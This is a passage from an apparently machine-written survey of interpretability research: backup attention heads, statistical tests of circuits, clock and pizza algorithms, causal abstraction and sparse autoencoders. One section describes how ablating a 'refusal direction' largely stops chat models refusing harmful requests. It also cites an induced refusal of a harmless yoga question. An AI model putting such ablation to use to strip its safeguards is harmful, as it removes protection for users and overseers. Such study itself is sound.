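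Gong and colleagues also find backups without relying on one striking anomaly. They ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the two-head example, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 after A is gone, whereas ablating the idle head has an effect of 0 both times. Measuring each head's effect in the intact model alone therefore couldn't distinguish B from the idle head. Given a random backup and a random non-backup head from GPT-2 small, their ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method they tried for estimating each head's importance in the intact model. A measure of which heads tend to be active together reaches 93%, but ablating the heads it selects matches ablating the known backups less closely than ablating those the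 ranking selects. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups, so the backups respond specifically to losing the name movers.

With the name movers removed, adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups roughly halved its incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal lowered it more, to 0.18, although ablating these heads changed the model's output rather differently from ablating the known backups. A circuit can therefore score well on completeness for one choice of K, the set of removed heads, even if it includes the wrong parts.

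Backup heads may also differ from copy-suppression heads in how the signal reaches them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions in Pythia-410M, another small language model. Ablating a group of heads entirely made the backup heads contribute more. Cutting only the direct connection from that group to the backup heads barely changed their contribution or slightly reduced it, while copy-suppression heads contributed more after such a cut. In that model, at least, the backup heads seem to depend on an indirect route, which a single account of self-repair would have to include.

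The simplest explanation of these results includes the backup heads in the circuit, since they are separate components with measurable effects. It leaves out an emergency system that detects damage and activates them, because nothing so far requires one.

### Testing circuits against chance

Completeness requires checking about 67 million subsets for a circuit of 26 heads, so nobody can test it exhaustively. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the search with statistical tests of the hypothesis that small subnetworks carry out a model's abilities. They set three strict requirements:

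- The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two artificial circuits passed all three tests. They came from transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a program, so the researchers knew the correct circuits in advance. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed two tests, and one that completes programming documentation passed one. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses a year later than a given one passed none.

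These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. The half-and-half test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail. The test for unnecessary connections removes one connection at a time from an otherwise complete circuit. This amounts to keeping K empty, so the test can label both members of a redundant pair unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness, but this doesn't show that the same connections would do nothing after damage. Passing is also limited evidence, because a circuit passes the first two tests when the data don't reveal a difference, and the researchers did not study how often the tests miss a real one.

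Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It is clearly not an arbitrary piece of the network, though it is neither exact nor as small as it could be.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Redundancy also depends on how a network was trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each part had few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping it able to do the task, then measured the size of what was left. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

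A search for the smallest working circuit would discard B in the two-head example, so the researchers also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance fell severely, which makes a full-strength backup elsewhere in the model unlikely. The ablation tested completeness for the case in which K is the whole circuit, but it could have missed weaker backups or backups for single parts.

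A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. These findings are about networks built to be simple. A dense model may do the same task with many overlapping parts, and an explanation as simple as a sparse model's circuit would then leave some of those parts out.

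### Other prompts and other ablations

Even a circuit that passes these tests may hold only for the prompts that researchers used to find it. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A better discovery method made circuits much more stable across fresh samples of the same kind of prompt, but they attribute the changes under rewording to the model itself. They doubt that researchers can easily find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Giving the circuit a new part for every template would be like giving the adding model's memory a new entry for every error.

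Some circuits are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for telling living from non-living things that shared 80 to 100% of their connections across random seeds and different subsets of the data. But changing the subset is a less demanding test than changing the wording. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that guarantees a degree of stability when the dataset changes. Its circuits were also smaller and generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than those found by the same discovery methods without the guarantee.

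Recurring across a task's examples doesn't show that a part belongs in the explanation of that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models on six tasks, including addition and indirect objects. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, 89% of the parts in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But with the same discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Many of the parts were general machinery that the model needs for almost everything. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of a typical example's neurons recurred in at least half of the examples.

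The discovery method affected which parts were in the circuit more than the task did. Two standard methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks that shared 56%. A part that only one method finds needs further evidence before it belongs in the explanation, whether or not it is labeled a backup.

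Conclusions can also change with the kind of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. When the researchers replaced the missing activations with activations from other inputs, the circuits worked better on that band in every model. With average activations the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, and with zeros it vanished. Zeroing most connections had pushed the larger models so far from their normal states that they got almost everything wrong, which left hardly any performance to compare.

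Ablating with average activations is milder, but it doesn't disturb every head equally. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where this ablation falls on their dose scale for two name movers in GPT-2 small. It fell outside the range between the two normal signals in 8% of sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other. If a researcher ablated each head and found more compensation for one, the reason might only be that the ablation disturbed that head more.

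## Does a network use one algorithm or several?

A circuit with more parts doesn't necessarily use more algorithms. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 31 and varied how training distributed corrections among the neurons. With a standard training method, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in one layer. When every neuron received a correction of the same size, it used about 254. Both networks represented numbers as angles and added the angles. Sager and colleagues call this procedure the algorithm and its implementation across neurons the circuit. The larger circuit tolerated the loss of neurons better, while the smaller one could learn subtraction about twice as fast.

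Algorithms are harder to tell apart than circuits, because two algorithms can produce the same answers and leave similar patterns in the weights. Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm a network uses even when it was small enough to test on every input.

### Matrices or cosets?

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group and call combining two of them multiplication. The networks in this dispute were given two rearrangements and had to output the single equivalent one. They had one hidden layer, in which each neuron added one number from the first rearrangement to one from the second. If the sum was negative, the neuron output zero. Otherwise it output the sum, which raised or lowered the scores of the 120 possible answers.

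Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representation theory to explain these networks. The theory assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a total called the trace. The correct answer has the highest trace, because undoing it puts every card back. With the simplest matrices, which are five by five, the trace counts the cards that return to their starting places. It is 5 for the correct answer and 3 for an answer with two cards swapped.

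Their evidence was substantial. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores cut the test loss by 70%. They also reported finding the matrix products in the neurons' activations, and ablating the parts the account relied on damaged performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. A neuron received only a few distinct values from each input, and the rearrangements that gave the same value formed a coset. One coset is the set of all 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 2.

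Suppose that a neuron helps to check whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves this card somewhere, and the second moves a card from somewhere into place 1. The neuron receives these numbers:

| Place | If the first rearrangement moves the card here | If the second moves a card from here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
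| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the two places match, the numbers cancel and the card ends up in place 1. If they differ, the sum is positive or negative. The neuron responds only to positive sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the negative ones. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identifies the rearrangement without multiplying any matrices.

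Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both inputs to the neurons, as it should if only cancellation matters, but fell to zero when they reversed only one. When they replaced the neurons' response with the absolute value of the sum, so that each neuron responded to negative sums too, the networks' errors shrank, which the matrix account does not predict.

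They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single 1 or −1. They could also explain why the scores had looked like traces. If the network counts the checks that a candidate and the true answer both pass, it counts the cards that the two put in the same place. An answer with two cards swapped agrees with the correct one on three, and its trace is also 3. Both accounts therefore predict the same pattern of scores.

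### The structure both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined how the neurons worked together. In the representation that the networks used most, each card corresponds to one of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The matrix for a rearrangement moves these vectors onto one another, just as turning a tetrahedron can move its corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the representation.

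A complete circuit contains a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, including pairs of a vector with itself. Each neuron's pair and one fixed direction shared by all the neurons determine its weights. Changing the inputs moves the vectors in each pair but only reorders the 25 pairs, because the circuit contains all of them. A candidate's score therefore depends only on how the candidate differs from the correct answer, so if the circuit gets one pair of inputs right, it gets every pair of inputs right.

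The neurons lower scores. The largest reductions to the correct answer's score would have to come from pairs of identical vectors, but the two inputs cancel in those pairs, so the neurons are inactive. For a wrong answer, the large reductions come from pairs of different vectors, whose neurons can be active.

Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that each neuron uses a single representation, and Stander and colleagues had noticed that each neuron responds the same way to all members of a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set.

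The new account also explained why the networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a puzzle it had not been designed to solve. The smallest ρ-set for the first has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the second has 10 and needs 100. Across all the representations, networks more often learned those with smaller minimum ρ-sets.

Wu and colleagues then tested the accounts with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy in less time than trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The proof based on ρ-sets took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It guaranteed 0% for roughly half, and the proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for all 100.

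Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. In 45% of the networks, the neurons did not all share a direction as they should have, or some of the pairs were missing. For the other 55%, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The ρ-set account is a good explanation of only about half the networks, although a failed proof may only reflect weak mathematics, and even the coset account describes something real in all of them.

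The comparison also weakens the evidence from the earlier interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have worked the way the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction. An account can therefore gain support by correctly predicting what breaks a circuit, even if it leaves out much of how the circuit works.

### Clocks and pizzas

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described an algorithm, later known as the clock algorithm, to explain how trained networks do modular addition. In this algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle on a dial and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

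Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to use a different algorithm, which they called the pizza algorithm. These networks averaged the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the dial. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is towards 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 degrees again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the dial the midpoint is in.

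The two methods need different operations. The clock requires multiplication, because the cosine of a sum of angles is a combination of products:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The pizza algorithm only needs something like an absolute value, which simple neurons can easily compute. But it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

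This weakness shows up in the scores. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the dial, the scores for a candidate answer c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other, so a network using this formula should be less confident about numbers that are further apart. The researchers isolated one dial in a network that gave both inputs constant attention, and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A second measure ranges from 0, if the correct answer's score depends only on the distance between a and b, to 1, if the distance doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for one that learned where to attend.

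When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention between these extremes, networks switched from pizza to clock as the strength increased, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some networks may have combined the two algorithms. A network usually runs several copies of its algorithm on dials that arrange the numbers differently, so that numbers opposite each other on one dial are closer on another. In the constant-attention network, accuracy was 32.8% with one dial and 91.4% with three. These copies make the circuit larger without adding another algorithm.

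### The case for one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network follow one scheme resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network that adds modulo 59 can't do exactly this, because 59 is prime. But each dial can narrow the answer to a group of numbers close together on that dial, and only the correct answer belongs to all the groups.

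The scheme implies that the number of dials a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this over a wide range of moduli. In all the designs they studied, nearly every first-layer neuron could be approximated as the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*.

They call the scheme an abstract algorithm and compare it to a method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They allow that clock and pizza circuits may compute the groups in very different ways. At this abstract level, their claim is compatible with two different algorithms underneath.

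Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks use the same representation. They model each first-layer neuron as:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. If they are equal in every neuron, the neurons record only the sum of the two positions on the dial, as in a pizza. If they vary independently, the neurons record both positions separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case can produce the clock's angle sum.

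In their experiments, the networks that were supposed to be clocks had nearly equal phases. They included a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, in which two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation among neurons sharing a dial. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had seemed to be a sign of a pizza. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention, formed a torus.

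Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all these networks as variations on a single scheme, because the pizza's disc is a projection of the torus. This is less informative than it seems, because the torus records both inputs in full, so any neurons that add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* will form a projection of it. The finding that supposed clocks contain the same disc as pizzas is more informative.

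Two further studies describe how the waves produce an answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron specialises in one frequency and that its output phase matches the sum of its input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same alignment for a generalised form of modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had listed the outputs of the pizza's neurons, which established what the neurons compute but not how. Not everyone has accepted the merger, since Sager and colleagues still check whether their networks use the standard computation or the alternative that Zhong and colleagues reported.

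Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm depends on the level of description, but evidence can count for or against it at each level. Equal accuracy isn't evidence either way, and similar geometry in one layer shows only that the networks share a stage. It would be better evidence if a simple, fixed rule could translate an intermediate result from one network into a form the other could use to finish the calculation correctly. Researchers would also need to derive the networks' different sensitivity to distance from a single formula with one adjustable setting. If each design needs its own exceptions, the combined account still describes two algorithms.

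### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text as one of many skills, so there is less reason to expect them to use a single method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several models to a small set of neurons that each apply a rough rule. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest total. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy on that problem more than disabling the same number of other important neurons.

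In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a more unified account of some of the same models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix. The position along the helix gives the size of a number, and the position around it gives a remainder, with separate coils for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum using a version of the clock algorithm. Altering activations according to this account changed the models' answers as expected, but the researchers couldn't determine exactly how the neurons combine the helices.

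The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with a period of 10, and one that responds to a broad range of sums can follow a much slower wave. The rough rules may therefore describe single neurons while the helix describes what they do together, much as cosets and representations each described part of the card-shuffling networks. The rules would still be needed. If the model rotates a helix, changing one coil should affect all sums in a regular way, whereas if it has only a collection of rules, the errors should follow the boundaries of the rules that the researchers disturbed.

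Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, appears to use two separate pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced these pathways in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using a simplified replacement for parts of the model, so their account may leave out other processes.

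Neither pathway could produce the answer alone, so they are better described as two parts of one method than as two complete methods. In the colleague's explanation of the adding model, by contrast, column addition and memory could each answer 23 + 34, so the explanation needs a rule for which one determines the model's answer.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a small causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result, and specify which part of the network corresponds to each variable. They then test each match with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching on that part of the network. If the match is right, patching should change the network's answer exactly as changing the corresponding variable changes the algorithm's answer. The share of tests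 that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we want to know whether it starts by adding the first two or the last two. Both algorithms give 9 for 2 + 3 + 4. While the network is working on that sum, a researcher replaces its intermediate result with the one from 5 + 1 + 6. The answer should change to 6 + 4 = 10 if the intermediate result is the sum of the first two numbers, and stay 9 (2 + 7) if it is the sum of the last two.

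Often no simple algorithm passes all the tests. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, propose combining several simple causal models and applying each to the inputs it fits. The network can then be in different computational states for different inputs. In versions of GPT-2 small trained on two toy tasks, arithmetic and logical expressions, the combinations described the networks more accurately than single models did. Combinations that explained a larger share of inputs tended to explain them less faithfully. A researcher can set a required level of faithfulness and find the combination that explains the most inputs at that level.

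Choosing a different causal model for each input can reveal that a network uses several algorithms, but it can also make a poor explanation look good. If each input gets one pass-or-fail test, an unrelated causal model might pass half the time by chance. A researcher who picks whichever of two such independent models passes on each input will then get a pass rate of about 75%. With three models the rate rises to about 87.5%, although none of them describes the network.

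The remedy is to assign models to inputs using one set of interventions and test the assignment on another. The explanation also has to include the rule for assigning models to inputs. In the adding model, an arbitrary division of the 10,000 sums between columns and memory takes up to 10,000 bits to state. Listing 50 sums that the memory handles takes about 450 bits. A rule that the memory handles sums above a certain frequency in training takes far fewer if the frequencies are already known.

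A combination of models is a finding if a rule correctly predicts which model will fit new inputs, and the case is stronger if researchers can locate and alter the signal that makes the network switch. If they can say which model fits only after they have seen the result, the combination is a patch. If a rule predicts well but nobody has found the switch, the network probably does use several algorithms, but the explanation is incomplete.

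### When too many explanations fit

Even when one explanation fits a network, others may fit it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 logical interpretations per circuit. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in a network, more than one algorithm could fit, and the same algorithm could fit in several places.

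Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Interchangeable parts, such as backup heads, give a network more than one sufficient circuit. And a function with two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Multiplicity is more serious if incompatible algorithms pass the same causal tests, because the evidence then doesn't justify calling one of them *the* algorithm.

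Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Someone who wants a unique explanation needs stricter criteria. The dispute over card shuffling gives the second reply some support, because both early accounts passed the tests their proponents had set, and the demand for a proof exposed what they had left out. But a stricter test can only distinguish between explanations that differ in their predictions about something it measures.

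*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem. Causal abstraction requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, but its definition doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. The paper proves that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

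This is possible because a powerful map can itself perform the computation that the algorithm is supposed to explain. If the adding model's activations contain both input numbers, a map could calculate from them whether there is a carry and label the result "the carry signal". It could also translate a changed carry back into activations that produce the desired answer. The match would then depend more on the map's computation than on the model's.

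One reply is to penalise the complexity of the map as well as that of the algorithm. This would count against a map that does the arithmetic itself, but Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, instead connect the question to generalisation and prediction. A map fitted to some inputs should keep working on new ones, which is a reason to reject a map that merely memorised the right interventions. This requirement is less useful for ruling out a map that has learned to do the task.

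Most researchers require in advance that the map be linear, so that it can compute little itself. This restriction is sensible if networks store their variables along directions in activation space. If they sometimes store them in other ways, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses.

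## Do the repairs to the linear-feature account show that it has failed?

Restricting causal maps to linear ones is reasonable only if networks store what they represent along directions in activation space. Refusal is a well-known example of something they seem to store this way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a candidate refusal direction. They repeated this at every layer and several positions in the text, then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

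If x is the list of activations and r is a direction of length 1, ablating the direction means replacing x with

x − (r · x) r

This removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest. Ablating r throughout each model largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

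Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one such direction. They trained directions to cause refusal when added, stop it when ablated, and otherwise leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. Mixtures sampled from these cones also controlled refusal, though in smaller models many from the larger cones worked poorly.

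The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, which doesn't rule out other directions that could each control it too.

Causing refusal by adding a direction is also weak evidence that the direction is a separate mechanism. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Each edge of the cone then has a cosine of about 0.45 with that direction (1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Adding activation along any edge would also push the model along that single direction. But ablating an edge would remove only 20% of the refusal signal, which would probably not stop refusals. So the successful ablations are better evidence for several directions.

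Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for independent directions, where ablating one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers can mix their signals. They found several independent directions, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together stopped refusals more often than ablating the direction found by averaging. However, they trained all the directions on the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

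*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. The directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, although the wording of the refusals differed. But on a common set of prompts, ablating the direction for a single kind stopped at most 14% of refusals in Gemma, 39% in Llama and 74% in Qwen, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87%.

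This pattern would arise if each refusal direction combined a part shared by all of them with a part specific to one kind of refusal. If the 11 directions all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared part, so adding any of them also adds much of that part. Ablating one removes only half of the shared signal. Averaging all 11 mostly cancels the separate parts, so ablating the average removes about 92% of the shared signal. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, in which a core of dictionary entries is active in all kinds of refusal and many others are specific to one or a few.

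Recognising harm may be a further part. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and others found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at a later token. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful when its refusal has been suppressed.

The later work therefore refutes the claim that refusal has only one direction, but it refines the claim that a single direction can control refusal by explaining when that works and what it leaves out.

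### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

The refusal direction is one application of a general account of how networks represent things. According to this account, a layer's activations x are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction of a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. There are more features than dimensions, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

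Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A network that sets negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the network detects the right features but underestimates their strengths. If all three are present, they cancel out and every measurement is 0. Superposition therefore requires that few features be active at a time.

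In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of this research programme is that networks represent features as directions and combine them by addition. The protective belt includes the assumptions that each feature occupies a single dimension, that sparse autoencoders recover the features, and that each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary therefore corresponds to one feature. When a dictionary gives odd results, researchers can attribute them to the autoencoder and keep the core.

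Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that blaming the autoencoder can be justified. They made artificial data by placing 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 at a time, so the core of the account was true by construction. They trained four types of autoencoder on the data, each with 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

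Failures like these don't count against the core of the linear-feature account. But a dictionary that reconstructs activations well isn't strong evidence for the account either, since it may have found few of the real features.

### Splitting, combining and absorbing

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries could provide a unique and complete list of features that do not break down into smaller ones. One reason to doubt this was feature splitting. In an example they cite, a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary.

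"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether larger dictionaries contain anything new by adding entries from a 1,536-entry dictionary for GPT-2 small to a 768-entry one. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. For instance, it had no close counterpart to an entry for the phrase "make sure". Other entries made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated existing ones. In all, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

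Larger dictionaries also combine features, because training rewards having few active entries. For example, a single entry for blue squares can replace separate entries for "blue" and "square", although it adds no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This autoencoder described each entry as a sum of about four parts, chosen from 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The parts accounted for 55% of the variation among the entries. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of an entry's parts and five possible entries, it chose the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

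Feature absorption, which David Chanin and others described in 2024, seems to have the same cause. A dictionary may have an entry that is active on words beginning with S but not on "short", because the entry for "short" already includes the direction for an initial S. The autoencoder can then reconstruct the activations for "short" equally well with one active entry instead of two. A researcher who took the S entry to be the model's own representation of initial letters would have to suppose that the model has a special mechanism for "short". The exception comes from how researchers train the autoencoder, so they don't need to add anything to their account of the model.

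### The part that dictionaries miss

Leask and colleagues studied dictionaries of several sizes for GPT-2 small. As the dictionaries grew 64-fold, from 768 entries to 49,152, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell from 2.72 to 1.21. The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, but the last reduced it by only 9%.

Some of the error comes from missing features such as "make sure". But the claim that undiscovered features account for the rest is compatible with any amount of error. To make this repair testable, a researcher would have to predict which features a larger dictionary will contain, or how much of the error they will remove.

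Researchers who trace circuits through features have to account for the error. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence each other on one prompt, to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such graphs include error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss so that the totals match the model's real activations. An error node can influence later features, but the graph does not explain what produced it.

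Error nodes are useful for tracking what a graph leaves out, because a graph is visibly incomplete when much of the influence passes through them. But they would be a poor explanation, because they take whatever value closes the gap, so no result could count against them.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts need more than one dimension. The circles that networks use for modular addition need two, and some language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes, or manifolds, for days, colours, temperatures and other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved the model's activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

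That experiment shows that the model uses the region between the two days, but it doesn't show that the curve matters. If each day had its own direction, moving from one to the other could also change the answers smoothly.

A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of entries that are active together and whose strengths give the position along it. It can also use different entries for different parts of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder on Llama and found a mixture of the two. Reconstructing a curve took many more entries than the dimensions it occupied, and the entries partly overlapped. On the curve for calendar years, some entries were active for years with the same final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

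This explains why steering with a single entry often works poorly. If an entry covers only one patch of a curve, turning it up pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. Treating each concept as one curve also changes what counts as simple, because it requires fewer entities than a long list of patches but adds a description of each curve's shape.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different dictionaries from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries with 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

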